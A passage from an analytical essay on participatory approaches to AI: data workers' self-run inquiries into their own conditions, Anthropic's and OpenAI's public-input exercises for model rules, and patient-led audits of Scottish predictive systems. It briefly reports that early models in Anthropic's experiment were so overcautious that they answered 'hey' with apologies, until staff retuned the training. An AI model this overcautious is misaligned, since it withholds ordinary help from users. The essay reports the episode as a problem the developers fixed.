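Miceli and her colleagues divide the method into four phases, though these overlapped in practice. The first was recruitment. Candidates had to do data work for an online platform or an outsourcing company and be involved in organising other workers. The project's organisers interviewed them, discussed the risks, and offered to read through the contracts and consent forms with them in their own language. They also helped with invoices and tax forms, which can make it hard for someone in Syria or Venezuela to receive money from Germany.

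In the second phase, the organisers taught research methods and data management in group sessions. They gave each worker an adviser who shared a language with the worker and, where possible, already knew them. Each worker or group then chose a question and asked colleagues about it through interviews, surveys or group discussions. Every inquiry had its own budget, which the worker managed and used to pay interviewees, illustrators and travel costs.

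In the third phase, workers chose a format for presenting the results to readers, viewers or listeners. Local lawyers checked each piece before publication, and the organisers changed names, blurred faces or distorted voices where workers wanted to stay anonymous. In the last phase, the organisers published the work under the worker's name or a pseudonym, with a licence that let anyone reuse it. They hoped journalists would quote the published pieces, so that workers would not have to keep reliving bad experiences in interviews. They also helped workers use the results in campaigns.

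The organisers paid €35 an hour, the most they could afford and about what an entry-level researcher earns at a German university. Each worker agreed to 50 to 70 hours over two to three months, for a total of €1,750 to €2,450. Pay for all 25 would therefore have been €43,750 to €61,250, about the size of the smallest single grant from the Alignment Project, the British fund for AI safety research. The whole project cost a good deal more, because these figures leave out the inquiry budgets, the lawyers, the translators and the organisers' salaries. *Our Methodology*, published by Data Workers' Inquiry, gives the length of an inquiry as two to four months, so some workers may have gone over their agreed hours.

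### Moderators in Essen

Three of the researchers worked in the German city of Essen for Telus, a Canadian outsourcing company, moderating Facebook and Instagram for Meta. They adapted Marx's questionnaire to their jobs, adding questions about work-life balance and whether moderation should count as a profession. Then they used it to interview colleagues for a podcast.

In the introduction to the podcast *From Data Workers to Data Workers*, Lais, Layla and Omar (2024) ask for better pay, more holiday and more help with their mental health. Their most unusual demand is for Germany to recognise content moderation as an official occupation. Omar, who had worked at Telus since 2017, explains that without recognition, several years of moderation look like a gap in a CV. An outside researcher would probably have asked about the disturbing videos first and might never have learned about the problem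 with CVs.

All three named Telus and Meta even though they had signed strict non-disclosure agreements and many of their colleagues' residence permits depended on the job. They used pseudonyms, had their voices distorted, and spoke German because colleagues might have recognised their accents in English. They were members of ver.di, a large German trade union, but the union gave them no legal protection, which they complained about in the podcast.

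Afterwards they turned their demands into a letter to members of the European Parliament, which Miceli read aloud there. Miceli also recalls supporting these workers when they founded a works council, the elected body that represents employees in a German workplace. The council did not result from the inquiry, however, because by Miceli and colleagues' account the three already had one when they joined.

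### Stranded in Nairobi

Botlhokwa Ranta joined the project with three colleagues from Sama, where she had moderated content for Meta. They had considered working together, but they had different interests and some conflicts, so they split up. Ranta decided to study what happened to migrant women, who faced sexual violence and harassment and depended on the company for their work visas.

Ranta's (2024) zine (a small illustrated booklet), *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation*, tells her own story and, under pseudonyms, those of other women. She moved from Soweto to Nairobi in 2021. When her sister died two months later, Ranta asked to moderate a different kind of content, but her supervisors refused because the team needed the hours. When a doctor recommended 14 days of rest during her pregnancy, her employer, Sama, had her working from home after three. Later, with her baby in critical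 care, she learned that Sama had been deducting health insurance contributions from her pay but had stopped forwarding them three months after she arrived.

Ranta was in a court case against Sama and Meta when she wrote this, so it is one side of a dispute. But research by the Fairwork Project, which studies working conditions, gives some independent support for the general picture. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* quotes its findings of unpaid overtime, discriminatory management and "dangerous levels of job strain" at Sama.

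Ranta collected many interviews and struggled to turn them into a single narrative. The organisers helped her with the structure and hired a copy editor. She turned down the first illustrators she saw and eventually chose a German illustrator and a Brazilian designer. Going back over stories of sexual violence distressed her so badly that the organisers brought in a trauma therapist, who was then available to all the researchers. Miceli wishes they had done this sooner.

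In January 2023 Sama announced that it was laying off its Meta moderators, and many of them went to court. According to Ranta, Sama would pay for foreign workers' flights home only if they accepted its severance offer. Those who refused were stuck in Nairobi with expired work permits and unpaid rent. In October 2023 Miceli helped Ranta contact Julia Kloiber of Superrr, a Berlin non-profit organisation, and Superrr and DAIR set up a fund, which became the best-known result of the inquiry.

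Miceli and colleagues report that the fund enabled 11 women to get new passports and tickets home. Ranta writes of 11 "people" and says some of the money went to landlords who had confiscated passports over unpaid rent. One woman she mentions received help with her rent as she gave up the court case to concentrate on her business, so perhaps not all 11 travelled. Ranta used money from the fund to take her own children home.

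Ranta was stranded herself, so she hardly needed research to learn that workers were stranded, though Miceli and colleagues describe this as something she learned through her inquiry. The project introduced her to people who could raise money, which the stranded women needed more than research findings.

### A freelancer in Colombia

Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, had worked for online data platforms for more than ten years while coping with a chronic illness and looking after relatives. She was the only member of her Facebook and WhatsApp groups of Latin American data workers to join the project, but she consulted the others throughout. In the introduction to her animated film, *Life of a Latin American Data Worker* (2024), she lists the three issues they agreed to cover: there was too little work, it arrived without warning, and most of it paid badly. Workers sometimes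 waited weeks for a task but had to stay available all the time in case one appeared.

Fuentes Anaya wrote the film's script with her peers and recorded the narration in Spanish, and an artist she knew drew the pictures. Miceli and colleagues write that the group decided not to name the platforms. But on the project's website, Fuentes Anaya says she worked mainly for Appen and wants the company to hear her message. Either she changed her mind or the decision applied only to the film.

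The group then wrote a joint statement of its demands, which Fuentes Anaya used as the basis for testimony at the European Parliament. The testimony was probably less formal than evidence to a committee. In *AI Workers Go To Brussels*, Casilli (2024) announced a three-hour "dialogue" that he and Miceli would hold at the Parliament on 21 November 2024 with Leïla Chaibi, a member from The Left group. Workers and organisers were due to come from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States, and anyone could register to attend. Nobody at such a meeting has to answer the speakers or write a report. Casilli called an earlier event, in February 2024, a turning point in the adoption of the EU's directive on platform work, but that event took place five months before the project launched its repository of inquiries.

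### Who chose the questions

Workers in the Data Workers' Inquiry had more freedom to set questions than patients had in most of the James Lind Alliance's partnerships. Nobody merged their questions with other people's or removed those that did not suit a format. Their questions vary widely, as a selection from the project's repository shows.

| Researcher | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan | Kenya | Trauma and drug dependency among Meta's moderators |
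| Mophat Okinyi | Kenya | What happened to workers when the platform Remotasks closed their accounts |
| James Mojez Oyange | Kenya | Companies that collect images of workers' bodies as training data |
| Roukaya al-Hammada | Lebanon | Syrian refugees who label data |
| Alexis Chávez | Latin America | Amazon Mechanical Turk's payment of workers in gift cards |
| Clara and B | France | People who pretend to be chatbots for Scale AI |

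Nearly all of these questions are about how companies treat workers, as the third of the five expectations would predict. This isn't a strong test, though, because the organisers had already chosen working conditions as the subject and gave out an adapted version of a questionnaire that Marx wrote to help workers see how employers exploited them. A labeller who worried mostly about misuse of the finished model could have raised this with colleagues, but would have had to fit it into a study of the workplace. The first expectation says roughly this about whoever holds the budget and frames the topic.

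The choice of workers probably mattered even more than the questionnaire. The project describes existing membership of a union, works council or similar group as "a decisive sampling criterion". This made sense because people who have organised before are more likely to know what an employer can do to them, and to have friends who will help if it happens. But they have also spent a lot of time thinking about what is wrong with their jobs. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) opened with the example of Fuentes Anaya more than a year before the project began. Data workers who like the flexible hours, or who have never met another data worker, would have been unlikely to take part.

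The selected researchers did not all agree. One openly supported free-market policies and criticised socialism. This led the organisers to ask whether they had assumed workers would share their politics, and they admit they have no settled answer.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, provides a little evidence about what data workers raise under a different arrangement. It is mostly about low pay, unpaid training and dead-end jobs, but it also has sections on training AI to automate jobs and on the risks of AI to society. A union is not a neutral host either, but the report suggests that data workers' concerns can extend to what the systems do once they are in use.

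The inquiries may still be accurate about conditions at Sama or Telus. The organisers never meant them as a survey, and 25 activists can describe a practice accurately without knowing how many other people it affects. But the selection of participants limits what the case can show about the fourth expectation, that people can define a problem only with pay, time, training and existing organisation. Everyone in the project had all four, so the case can't show which were necessary.

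### What workers still did not control

Workers owned their pieces and appeared as the authors. Because of this, Miceli and colleagues report, people at academic presentations sometimes asked what the organisers had contributed if the workers had done the research. Universities also gave little credit for zines and podcasts.

The organisers contributed a great deal, and this worried them. Miceli writes that every edit she suggested felt like "a small betrayal", because it made a piece clearer but less like the person who wrote it. The organisers also controlled the money. Workers could decide how to spend an inquiry's budget but not how large it was, and the project's only income was what the organisers raised. DAIR relies partly on foundations. The MacArthur Foundation's page on *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists a grant of $800,000 in 2025.

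The non-disclosure agreements stayed in force throughout, so it remained illegal to publish a company's instructions to its moderators, even though a lawyer could identify risky sentences and a sound engineer could disguise a voice. Casilli, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes, describes moderators' contracts as "really NDAs disguised as work contracts". Data workers risked their jobs, and sometimes their visas, by describing their work, whereas residents in the Massachusetts housing study could ask their neighbours almost anything and publish the answers.

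### Whether companies or researchers responded

Miceli and colleagues write that the project's findings "have directly informed policymakers". They cite Miceli's own essay, in which she mentions the panel at the European Parliament and policymakers' use of the repository, but no law or rule that changed as a result. She acknowledges that the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry".

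The same seems to be true at the end of 2026. Sama's managers responded to the Fairwork Project's findings by promising better conditions. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* cites continuing lawsuits and protests as a sign that the problems persist. This is weak evidence, because a lawsuit over layoffs in 2023 reveals little about how a company treats its staff two years later. But complaints about the wider industry continue. Ciraolo (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, describes a report that accuses Outlier, a platform for training AI, of underpaying and tracking its workers and passing their data to third parties without consent. Luciana (2026), in *This is Capitalism*, one of the project's newer inquiries, documents impossible productivity targets at companies in Spain that do data work for Apple.

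Companies had little reason to respond, which fits the fifth expectation. Data workers could in principle put pressure on AI developers by refusing to work, as AIDS patients could by refusing to enrol in trials, but a developer can replace labellers far more easily than a trial could replace patients. When Remotasks closed the accounts of thousands of workers in African countries in March 2024, Okinyi could only study what happened to the people who lost their income.

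The clearest results have been among workers. Data labellers in Kenya founded the Data Labelers Association to press for better protection, and the project helped to organise its launch. In an account published by Data Workers' Inquiry, the founders thank the works council in Essen for strategic advice. They give the most credit for early support to another organisation, Siasa Place, so the association might well have existed without the inquiries. SUPERRR's *Data Work* notes that Joan Kinyua, one of the association's founders, had taken part in an international meeting of workers before the launch.

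The organisers are now putting more effort into this side of the work. In late November 2026 DAIR and Superrr held the first meeting of Data Workers United, an international network, and more than a hundred people joined online. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that Data Workers United plans two years of training and support for labour disputes, with money from a philanthropic network belonging to Pierre Omidyar, founder of eBay, and his wife Pam. One participant asked how to organise where there is no community of data workers, and the inquiries had left out people in that position.

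The project has also tried to influence international law. The Data Workers' Inquiry *Papers and Reports* page describes a report that used the inquiries to recommend changes to a draft convention on platform work, which the International Labour Organization was due to vote on in June 2026. Governments, employers' groups and unions negotiate these conventions, so workers would at least be addressing people whose job is to consider their proposals.

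There is much less sign of an effect on AI safety research. The closest example is a 2025 paper by Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues on the role of expertise in moderating harmful content. Gebrekidan, a co-author, had written one of the inquiries, which according to Miceli showed how platforms hired too few moderators to stop posts that incited killings during the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. But Miceli and Gebru also co-wrote the paper, so it is not a case of outside researchers taking up a worker's question.

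Some of the inquiries raise questions that safety researchers could use. Yasser Alrayes made a short film about labellers in Syria who received too little training, and a Brazilian worker using the name Ruba made another about strict time limits and unclear rules. Miceli thinks these two pieces show a link between poor working conditions and poor training data. A film about a few people's experience cannot show how large the effect is, but an AI company could measure it fairly cheaply by giving the same material to labellers with different deadlines and amounts of training and comparing their labels. If rushed workers made more mistakes about which answers were dangerous, models trained on their labels would probably make more mistakes too. Data workers would be good at choosing which deadlines and instructions to compare, although most of them could not legally show an outside researcher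 the ones they work under now.

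## AI developers asking the public for input

Data workers could choose their own subjects, but no company had to respond to their findings. Some AI developers have instead invited the public to help decide how their models should behave. A developer that asks for advice has some reason to listen, but it also chooses the subject, the participants and the method. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft asked about model behaviour rather than what safety researchers should study, so their exercises are only indirect evidence about research agendas. They are better evidence of which decisions a developer will share voluntarily.

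### A thousand Americans and a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model in training learns to give answers like it. As of 2023, Anthropic's employees had chosen all the principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list instead.

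For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools did not let the researchers match by race. People could take part only if they had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this filter, many participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements.

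The filter probably skewed the sample towards people interested in the technology. Huang and colleagues assumed it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but far more people have heard of a product than have both read about it and discussed it. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software could not have joined if they had never heard of generative AI.

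The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and participants normally had to cast 30 votes before they could write anything. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which seems to be the number per statement.)

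Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a shorter account on the company's website, calls this "an online deliberation process", but participants could not discuss anything with each other. Huang and colleagues list discussion among the improvements they want to make.

### From votes to training principles

CIP moderated the statements using criteria the two organisations had set beforehand, and only 275 remained. It removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, as well as statements that asked for something a chatbot could not do or that concerned the product rather than its values. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything, although AI agents that can send email have since made this a practical question. Another participant wanted to bar people with a criminal record from using AI. Many people would dislike that idea, but it was about who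 should have access to the system, and the criteria excluded such statements. The third of the five expectations, that affected people ask more about institutions, is therefore hard to test here.

To decide which statements had enough support, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score from 0 to 1, called group-aware consensus. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.72. If nearly everyone in one group agreed and almost no one in the other did, the score would be close to 0, even if the first group was much larger. One statement that put individual liberty above collective welfare and another that put the common good first both failed because the groups didn't agree on them.

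The cutoff score of 0.723 came from the length of Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They matched the number to make the training likely to work and the two models comparable, which are good reasons in an experiment. But half of the 275 statements scored 0.70 or more, so some with wide support must have just missed the cutoff.

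*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a comparison of AI training with legal reasoning, welcomes the method as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority that is large enough, and votes differently enough, for the software to treat it as a separate group. But thirty deaf participants would have become part of one of the two big groups. In practice, participants were considerate about disability, and a principle in favour of accessible and adaptable responses had enough support to be included.

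Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This probably lost less meaning than when the James Lind Alliance's partnerships reworded patients' questions, because participants knew they were writing rules for a chatbot. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

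### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school maths. Human raters also compared their answers and found no clear difference in helpfulness. For harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players, which means that it should win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just significant, while Anthropic's website reports no significant difference. (The paper's table labels the scores "Harmfulness", but the discussion treats a higher score as better.)

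The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, especially disability. The test includes questions that the accompanying text does not give enough information to answer, to check whether a model falls back on a stereotype. Huang and colleagues conclude that public participation can reduce bias "without sacrificing performance", which is a lot to conclude from one model of each kind. Two models that Anthropic trained separately on the same constitution might also differ a little, and the experiment can't show which of the public's principles accounted for the difference.

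Following the public's rules made the model's answers to opinion-poll questions two or three percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. This may be what participants wanted, since they had asked for impartiality. The model was more forthcoming about facts. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

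None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, researchers had still not investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

### What Anthropic had fixed

Participants made one of the main decisions in the experiment and had no part in the others.

| Decision | Who made it |
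|---|---|
| Whom to ask, and about what | Anthropic and CIP |
| Which statements to allow | CIP, under criteria agreed with Anthropic |
| Which of the allowed statements had the most support | Participants |
| How many ideas to keep | The researchers, to match Anthropic's constitution |
| How much harmlessness should count against helpfulness | Anthropic |
| Whether to use the results in a product | Anthropic |

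The balance between harmlessness and helpfulness mattered more than Anthropic had expected. Early versions of both models put so much weight on harmlessness that they might answer "hey" with an apology for their previous inappropriate responses. Staff adjusted the training until the models became less annoying. How cautious a chatbot should be is a question of values, and the public might well have had views on it, but nobody asked the participants. They also didn't vote on what the model should do when two of their principles conflicted.

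The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake". If few of the prompts concerned disability, for example, the principle about accessibility would have had little effect.

Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research, according to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3. The research therefore affected a widely used model, although Anthropic decided which principle to take.

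### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to set rules for AI. OpenAI said in its announcement that the results would not bind the company, at least for the time being. The practical difficulties OpenAI mentions include recruiting people across the digital divide and turning many viewpoints into one coherent result. In January 2024 the company announced a Collective Alignment team to gather public input and use it to shape its models.

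The team's work feeds into the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports early pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller exercise that August, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English.

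Each participant saw five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. They did this without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

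The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might have matched participants' even where the document was vague. Participants could also have preferred an answer without accepting the rule behind it.

To find possible changes, OpenAI had a researcher read the participants' responses and an AI model look for patterns of disagreement. The researcher noticed some things the model missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

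LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content but did not adopt participants' other wishes for tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI had a fair argument for being careful about tailored political content, because a participant who reads one persuasive message can't see what would happen if someone sent millions of them, each written for a different voter. But OpenAI could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again.

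Public input also has the least influence on the most important rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules users and developers cannot override include those against contributing to catastrophic risks or physical harm. These are the rules closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. Any employee can propose a change to the document, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, but members of the public have no vote on them.

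In January 2026, OpenAI released much of what the same participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. These show much more disagreement than a single percentage does. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and omits both of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects participants' dominant views.

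They then tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When the criteria favoured one of two new answers, people preferred that answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, and ordered about three in four pairs correctly. They therefore predict the group's preferences reasonably well but an individual's fairly poorly. OpenAI presents the dataset as a research tool, and its release did not change any rules.

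Microsoft used a simpler method in September 2026, when it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* because it wanted feedback (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The 37-page draft should guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft had already chosen the code's main aim, keeping humans in control. Arnstein would have called this consultation. An open request for comments also tends to attract people who already follow the subject, while a survey company can at least look for people who don't.

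### What other AI projects leave open

Large developers are not unusual in keeping the main decisions to themselves. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. The systems had uses such as education, healthcare and content moderation, so the review is a useful baseline for academic practice before discussion of AI centred on chatbots.

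All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explained its results. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them comment on the model, for example on which information it should use. Project leads chose most or all of the participants in 74 projects. Three projects involved members of the community throughout. Of the 68 that collected people's preferences through surveys, interviews or similar methods, 57 did so only once.

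None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let participants rule out the use of AI. This is partly because the review included only papers that described the design of an AI system. If residents had persuaded a council to hire more staff instead of buying software, the project would probably not have led to such a paper. The finding therefore applies only to the work that researchers call participatory AI design, and people may be able to reject AI elsewhere.

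The researchers were often unhappy about these limits. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 of them, who blamed short deadlines, funding and instructions from above. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes public bodies that were legally required to use AI tools, so people could discuss only how to use them.

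Commercial developers seem to involve affected people even less. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking each mostly about one particular system. While 32% thought their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Many more, 58%, had involved users, probably because a company loses money when users dislike the product.

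Kallina and colleagues also found no significant difference in involvement between systems that affected a group and systems that did not. This evidence is weak because a survey this small could easily miss a real difference: 11% of 130 is about 14 people, and 4% is about five. Most respondents came from a website for paid research participants, where the researchers could not select AI workers directly. Still, the gap between who is affected and who takes part is large enough to take seriously.

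Ten interviews help to explain this. Nearly all the interviewees said that managers, or a client's managers, had set the system's objective. None described setting it with users or other affected people, though three had used outside views to check it. One interviewee had warned managers about serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that they cared only about bad publicity: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

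### Participation-washing and the developers' defence

Critics call such exercises participation-washing, since participants cannot change their aims. Delgado and colleagues discuss a similar charge, "pseudo-participation", which earlier writers made against projects where people only choose among or evaluate options prepared by others. Another complaint is that companies get something useful from participants without giving up any control. OpenAI's participants, for example, produced thousands of criteria that researchers can use to score models.

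The charge fits OpenAI's 2025 survey better than Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI prepared the prompts and the answers, although participants could write their own criteria. Anthropic's participants could propose any rule, though moderators could remove it later. Neither group could question whether the company should build the system, who should have access to it or which risks its researchers should study. This roughly matches the first and second expectations for cases where people join after someone else has settled the budget and the subject.

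But "washing" also suggests an attempt to deceive, and there is little sign of that. Anthropic published a list of its subjective decisions, including the embarrassing ones. Huang and colleagues warn that their work could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run. Anthropic was less careful when it said that members of the public had "collectively directed the behavior" of a model, since they had influenced only one part of its training.

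Developers make three main arguments for these methods, and the first concerns the sample. A survey of a thousand people can include those who belong to no organisation, whereas the Massachusetts study and the Data Workers' Inquiry recruited mostly through existing groups or among people who were already active. This is an advantage for questions that concern everyone, such as whether a chatbot should give political opinions, but it helps much less with harms that fall on a few people. A sample of a thousand American adults would include no content moderators from Nairobi and perhaps only a handful of people who had lost benefits because of an algorithm, whose votes would count no more than anyone else's.

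OpenAI's process was also faster. OpenAI based its prompts on the February 2025 Model Spec and announced changes that August, while the full ownership measure in Massachusetts took six years. But OpenAI saved some of that time by not letting participants choose the questions or check the conclusions.

The developers' best argument is that they can act on the answers. CIP argues that public input is crucial because AI will affect how people work and communicate on a huge scale, and a developer can write that input directly into a model's rules. A change to the Model Spec may alter what ChatGPT does by default for everyone who uses it. None of the data workers' films or podcasts had a comparable effect. Changes to the Model Spec still take time to have their full effect, since OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow it.

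Developers could also use these methods to set research priorities. Polis can collect research questions as easily as rules for a chatbot, so a company could ask people which harms its safety team should study next and pay those with direct experience of a harm to help choose among the answers. It could also promise beforehand to spend a fixed share of its research budget on the chosen questions. A company would find this promise the hardest part to accept because it would lose control of some of its research money.

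## Patients and parents auditing predictive systems

An organisation that refuses to give the public a say over its research budget might still let people test a system it already uses. Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a British project, is building tools for this. The University of Glasgow leads the project, which has £3.5 million of public research money from the Responsible AI UK programme. According to the university's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), more than 30 researchers from seven universities work on it with 28 partner organisations. In February 2026 the project released a free auditing tool for people with little background in AI.

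An audit checks evidence against a set of criteria, as when an accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules. AI has far fewer agreed rules, so whoever chooses the criteria largely determines what an audit can find, and specialists normally choose them. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) defines a participatory audit as one in which the people who experience a system's effects set the standards.

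Developers seldom ask outsiders for that much. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, the most common ways of involving them were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%).

### How an audit runs

The person or organisation that starts an audit, whom the project calls the instigator, first describes the system in plain language. The instigator might be a hospital checking software it has built or a council deciding whether to buy some. The instigator then invites people who use the system and people it affects.

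The software then guides these participants through the audit. It prompts them to name possible good and bad effects, helps them create a measure for each, and has them judge whether the system passes or fails on their own criteria. The instigator collects the results and decides what to do about them.

A patients' group could download the tool and start its own audit, but it would have trouble describing a system somebody else had built. The project's method makes some allowance for this through a clickable diagram, which O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson present in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*. Auditors first indicate whether a system makes predictions or generates content, then how much access they have to it, and the suggested steps depend on their answers. Auditors who can't see inside a system would have to work mainly from its output.

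O'Hara and colleagues avoid the word "harm" because they find it too subjective. They use "event" for anything an AI system triggers that may affect someone, and auditors can rate an event's likelihood and size. Events can be good or bad, but somebody still has to decide which are good. An automated warning about a child might be welcome to one parent and insulting to another.

### Seventeen people and two systems

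In *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (2026), Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues describe workshops they ran to find out what help such auditors need. The 17 participants had no expertise in AI. They were patient representatives, teachers and parents, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026).

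Patients and parents examined two systems. Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA) estimates how likely a person is to need emergency hospital care in the next year. Responsible AI UK's *PHAWM* page reports that SPARRA produces monthly scores for about 80% of people living in Scotland, so most of the patients in the workshops probably had a score. The School Attachment Monitor (SAM) is a Glasgow prototype that analyses recordings of children aged 5 to 9 during a storytelling task. It is meant to help psychologists identify children who lack a secure bond with their caregivers. Specialists disagree on the right answers for SAM's data, which makes its mistakes hard to count.

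*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the SPARRA workshops. The researchers advertised through posters, social media and community organisations, and chose 12 of the 96 volunteers, prioritising marginalised groups. Those 12 are probably among the 17, which would mean that only five people looked at SAM. The SPARRA group met for three two-hour workshops between October and December 2024, with ten people at the second and nine at the third. Participants received £40 a session, £1,240 in total.

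Participants wanted audits before release and after every major change. All 17 felt strongly that affected people should help develop AI systems, ideally from the design stage, which SPARRA had long passed. They had just volunteered for workshops on the subject, so they were likely to hold this view.

Participants found it fairly easy to name harms. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the 2026 study, lists several: outsiders exploiting patients' data, stigma for families whom SAM labels, and professionals relying on SAM's results without knowing a child's circumstances. The summary is a sales page and therefore a poor source, but another harm it lists closely matches the researchers' own account of the SPARRA workshops, which makes the rest of the list somewhat more credible.

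Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues report that participants also gave examples of impacts missing from current lists of AI risks and harms. These examples would be good evidence for participatory auditing if they were serious harms that experts had overlooked. But some may be benefits, which participants had insisted on recording and which a list of harms leaves out. Others may seem to be missing only because published lists are too general to include specific worries about Scottish hospitals. A better test would have experts and patients audit the same system separately and compare their findings. Responsible AI UK notes that experts had already found bias in SPARRA, so the patients' lists would need to add to that.

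### From a worry to a measure

In the SPARRA group's first workshop, participants filled in a grid of whom the scores might affect and whether each effect would be good or bad. Facilitators consolidated the bad effects into seven harms, and in the second workshop participants rated each harm for likelihood and impact. Most of the ratings were close together, but one harm was rated clearly highest: "Inaccurate scores for patients with low resource access can lead to untimely diagnoses."

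The facilitators probably helped with that wording, but the idea is simple. Someone who struggles to get to a doctor has fewer medical records, so SPARRA has less data and may get their risk wrong. The worry is as much about living conditions as about software, which fits the third of the five expectations.

Facilitators then explained what a measure is and which ones SPARRA's developers already used. Participants worked on their own and then in groups. They decided to use income or employment status to identify patients with poor access. Several favoured parity, meaning that these patients' average score should equal everyone else's.

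Nobody could calculate this, because SPARRA's data include neither income nor employment status. The NHS could start collecting them, but some patients might then worry more about who else could see their data. An auditor could instead use the deprivation level of a patient's neighbourhood, but this would misclassify poor people who live in rich areas.

Parity is also the wrong test for this harm. Suppose 12% of patients with poor access will need emergency admission next year, compared with 8% of everyone else. (These figures are invented.)

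| | Poor access | Everyone else | Parity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who will need emergency admission | 12% | 8% | |
| Average score from an accurate model | 12% | 8% | Fails |
| Average score from a model that misses illness in patients with few records | 8% | 8% | Passes |

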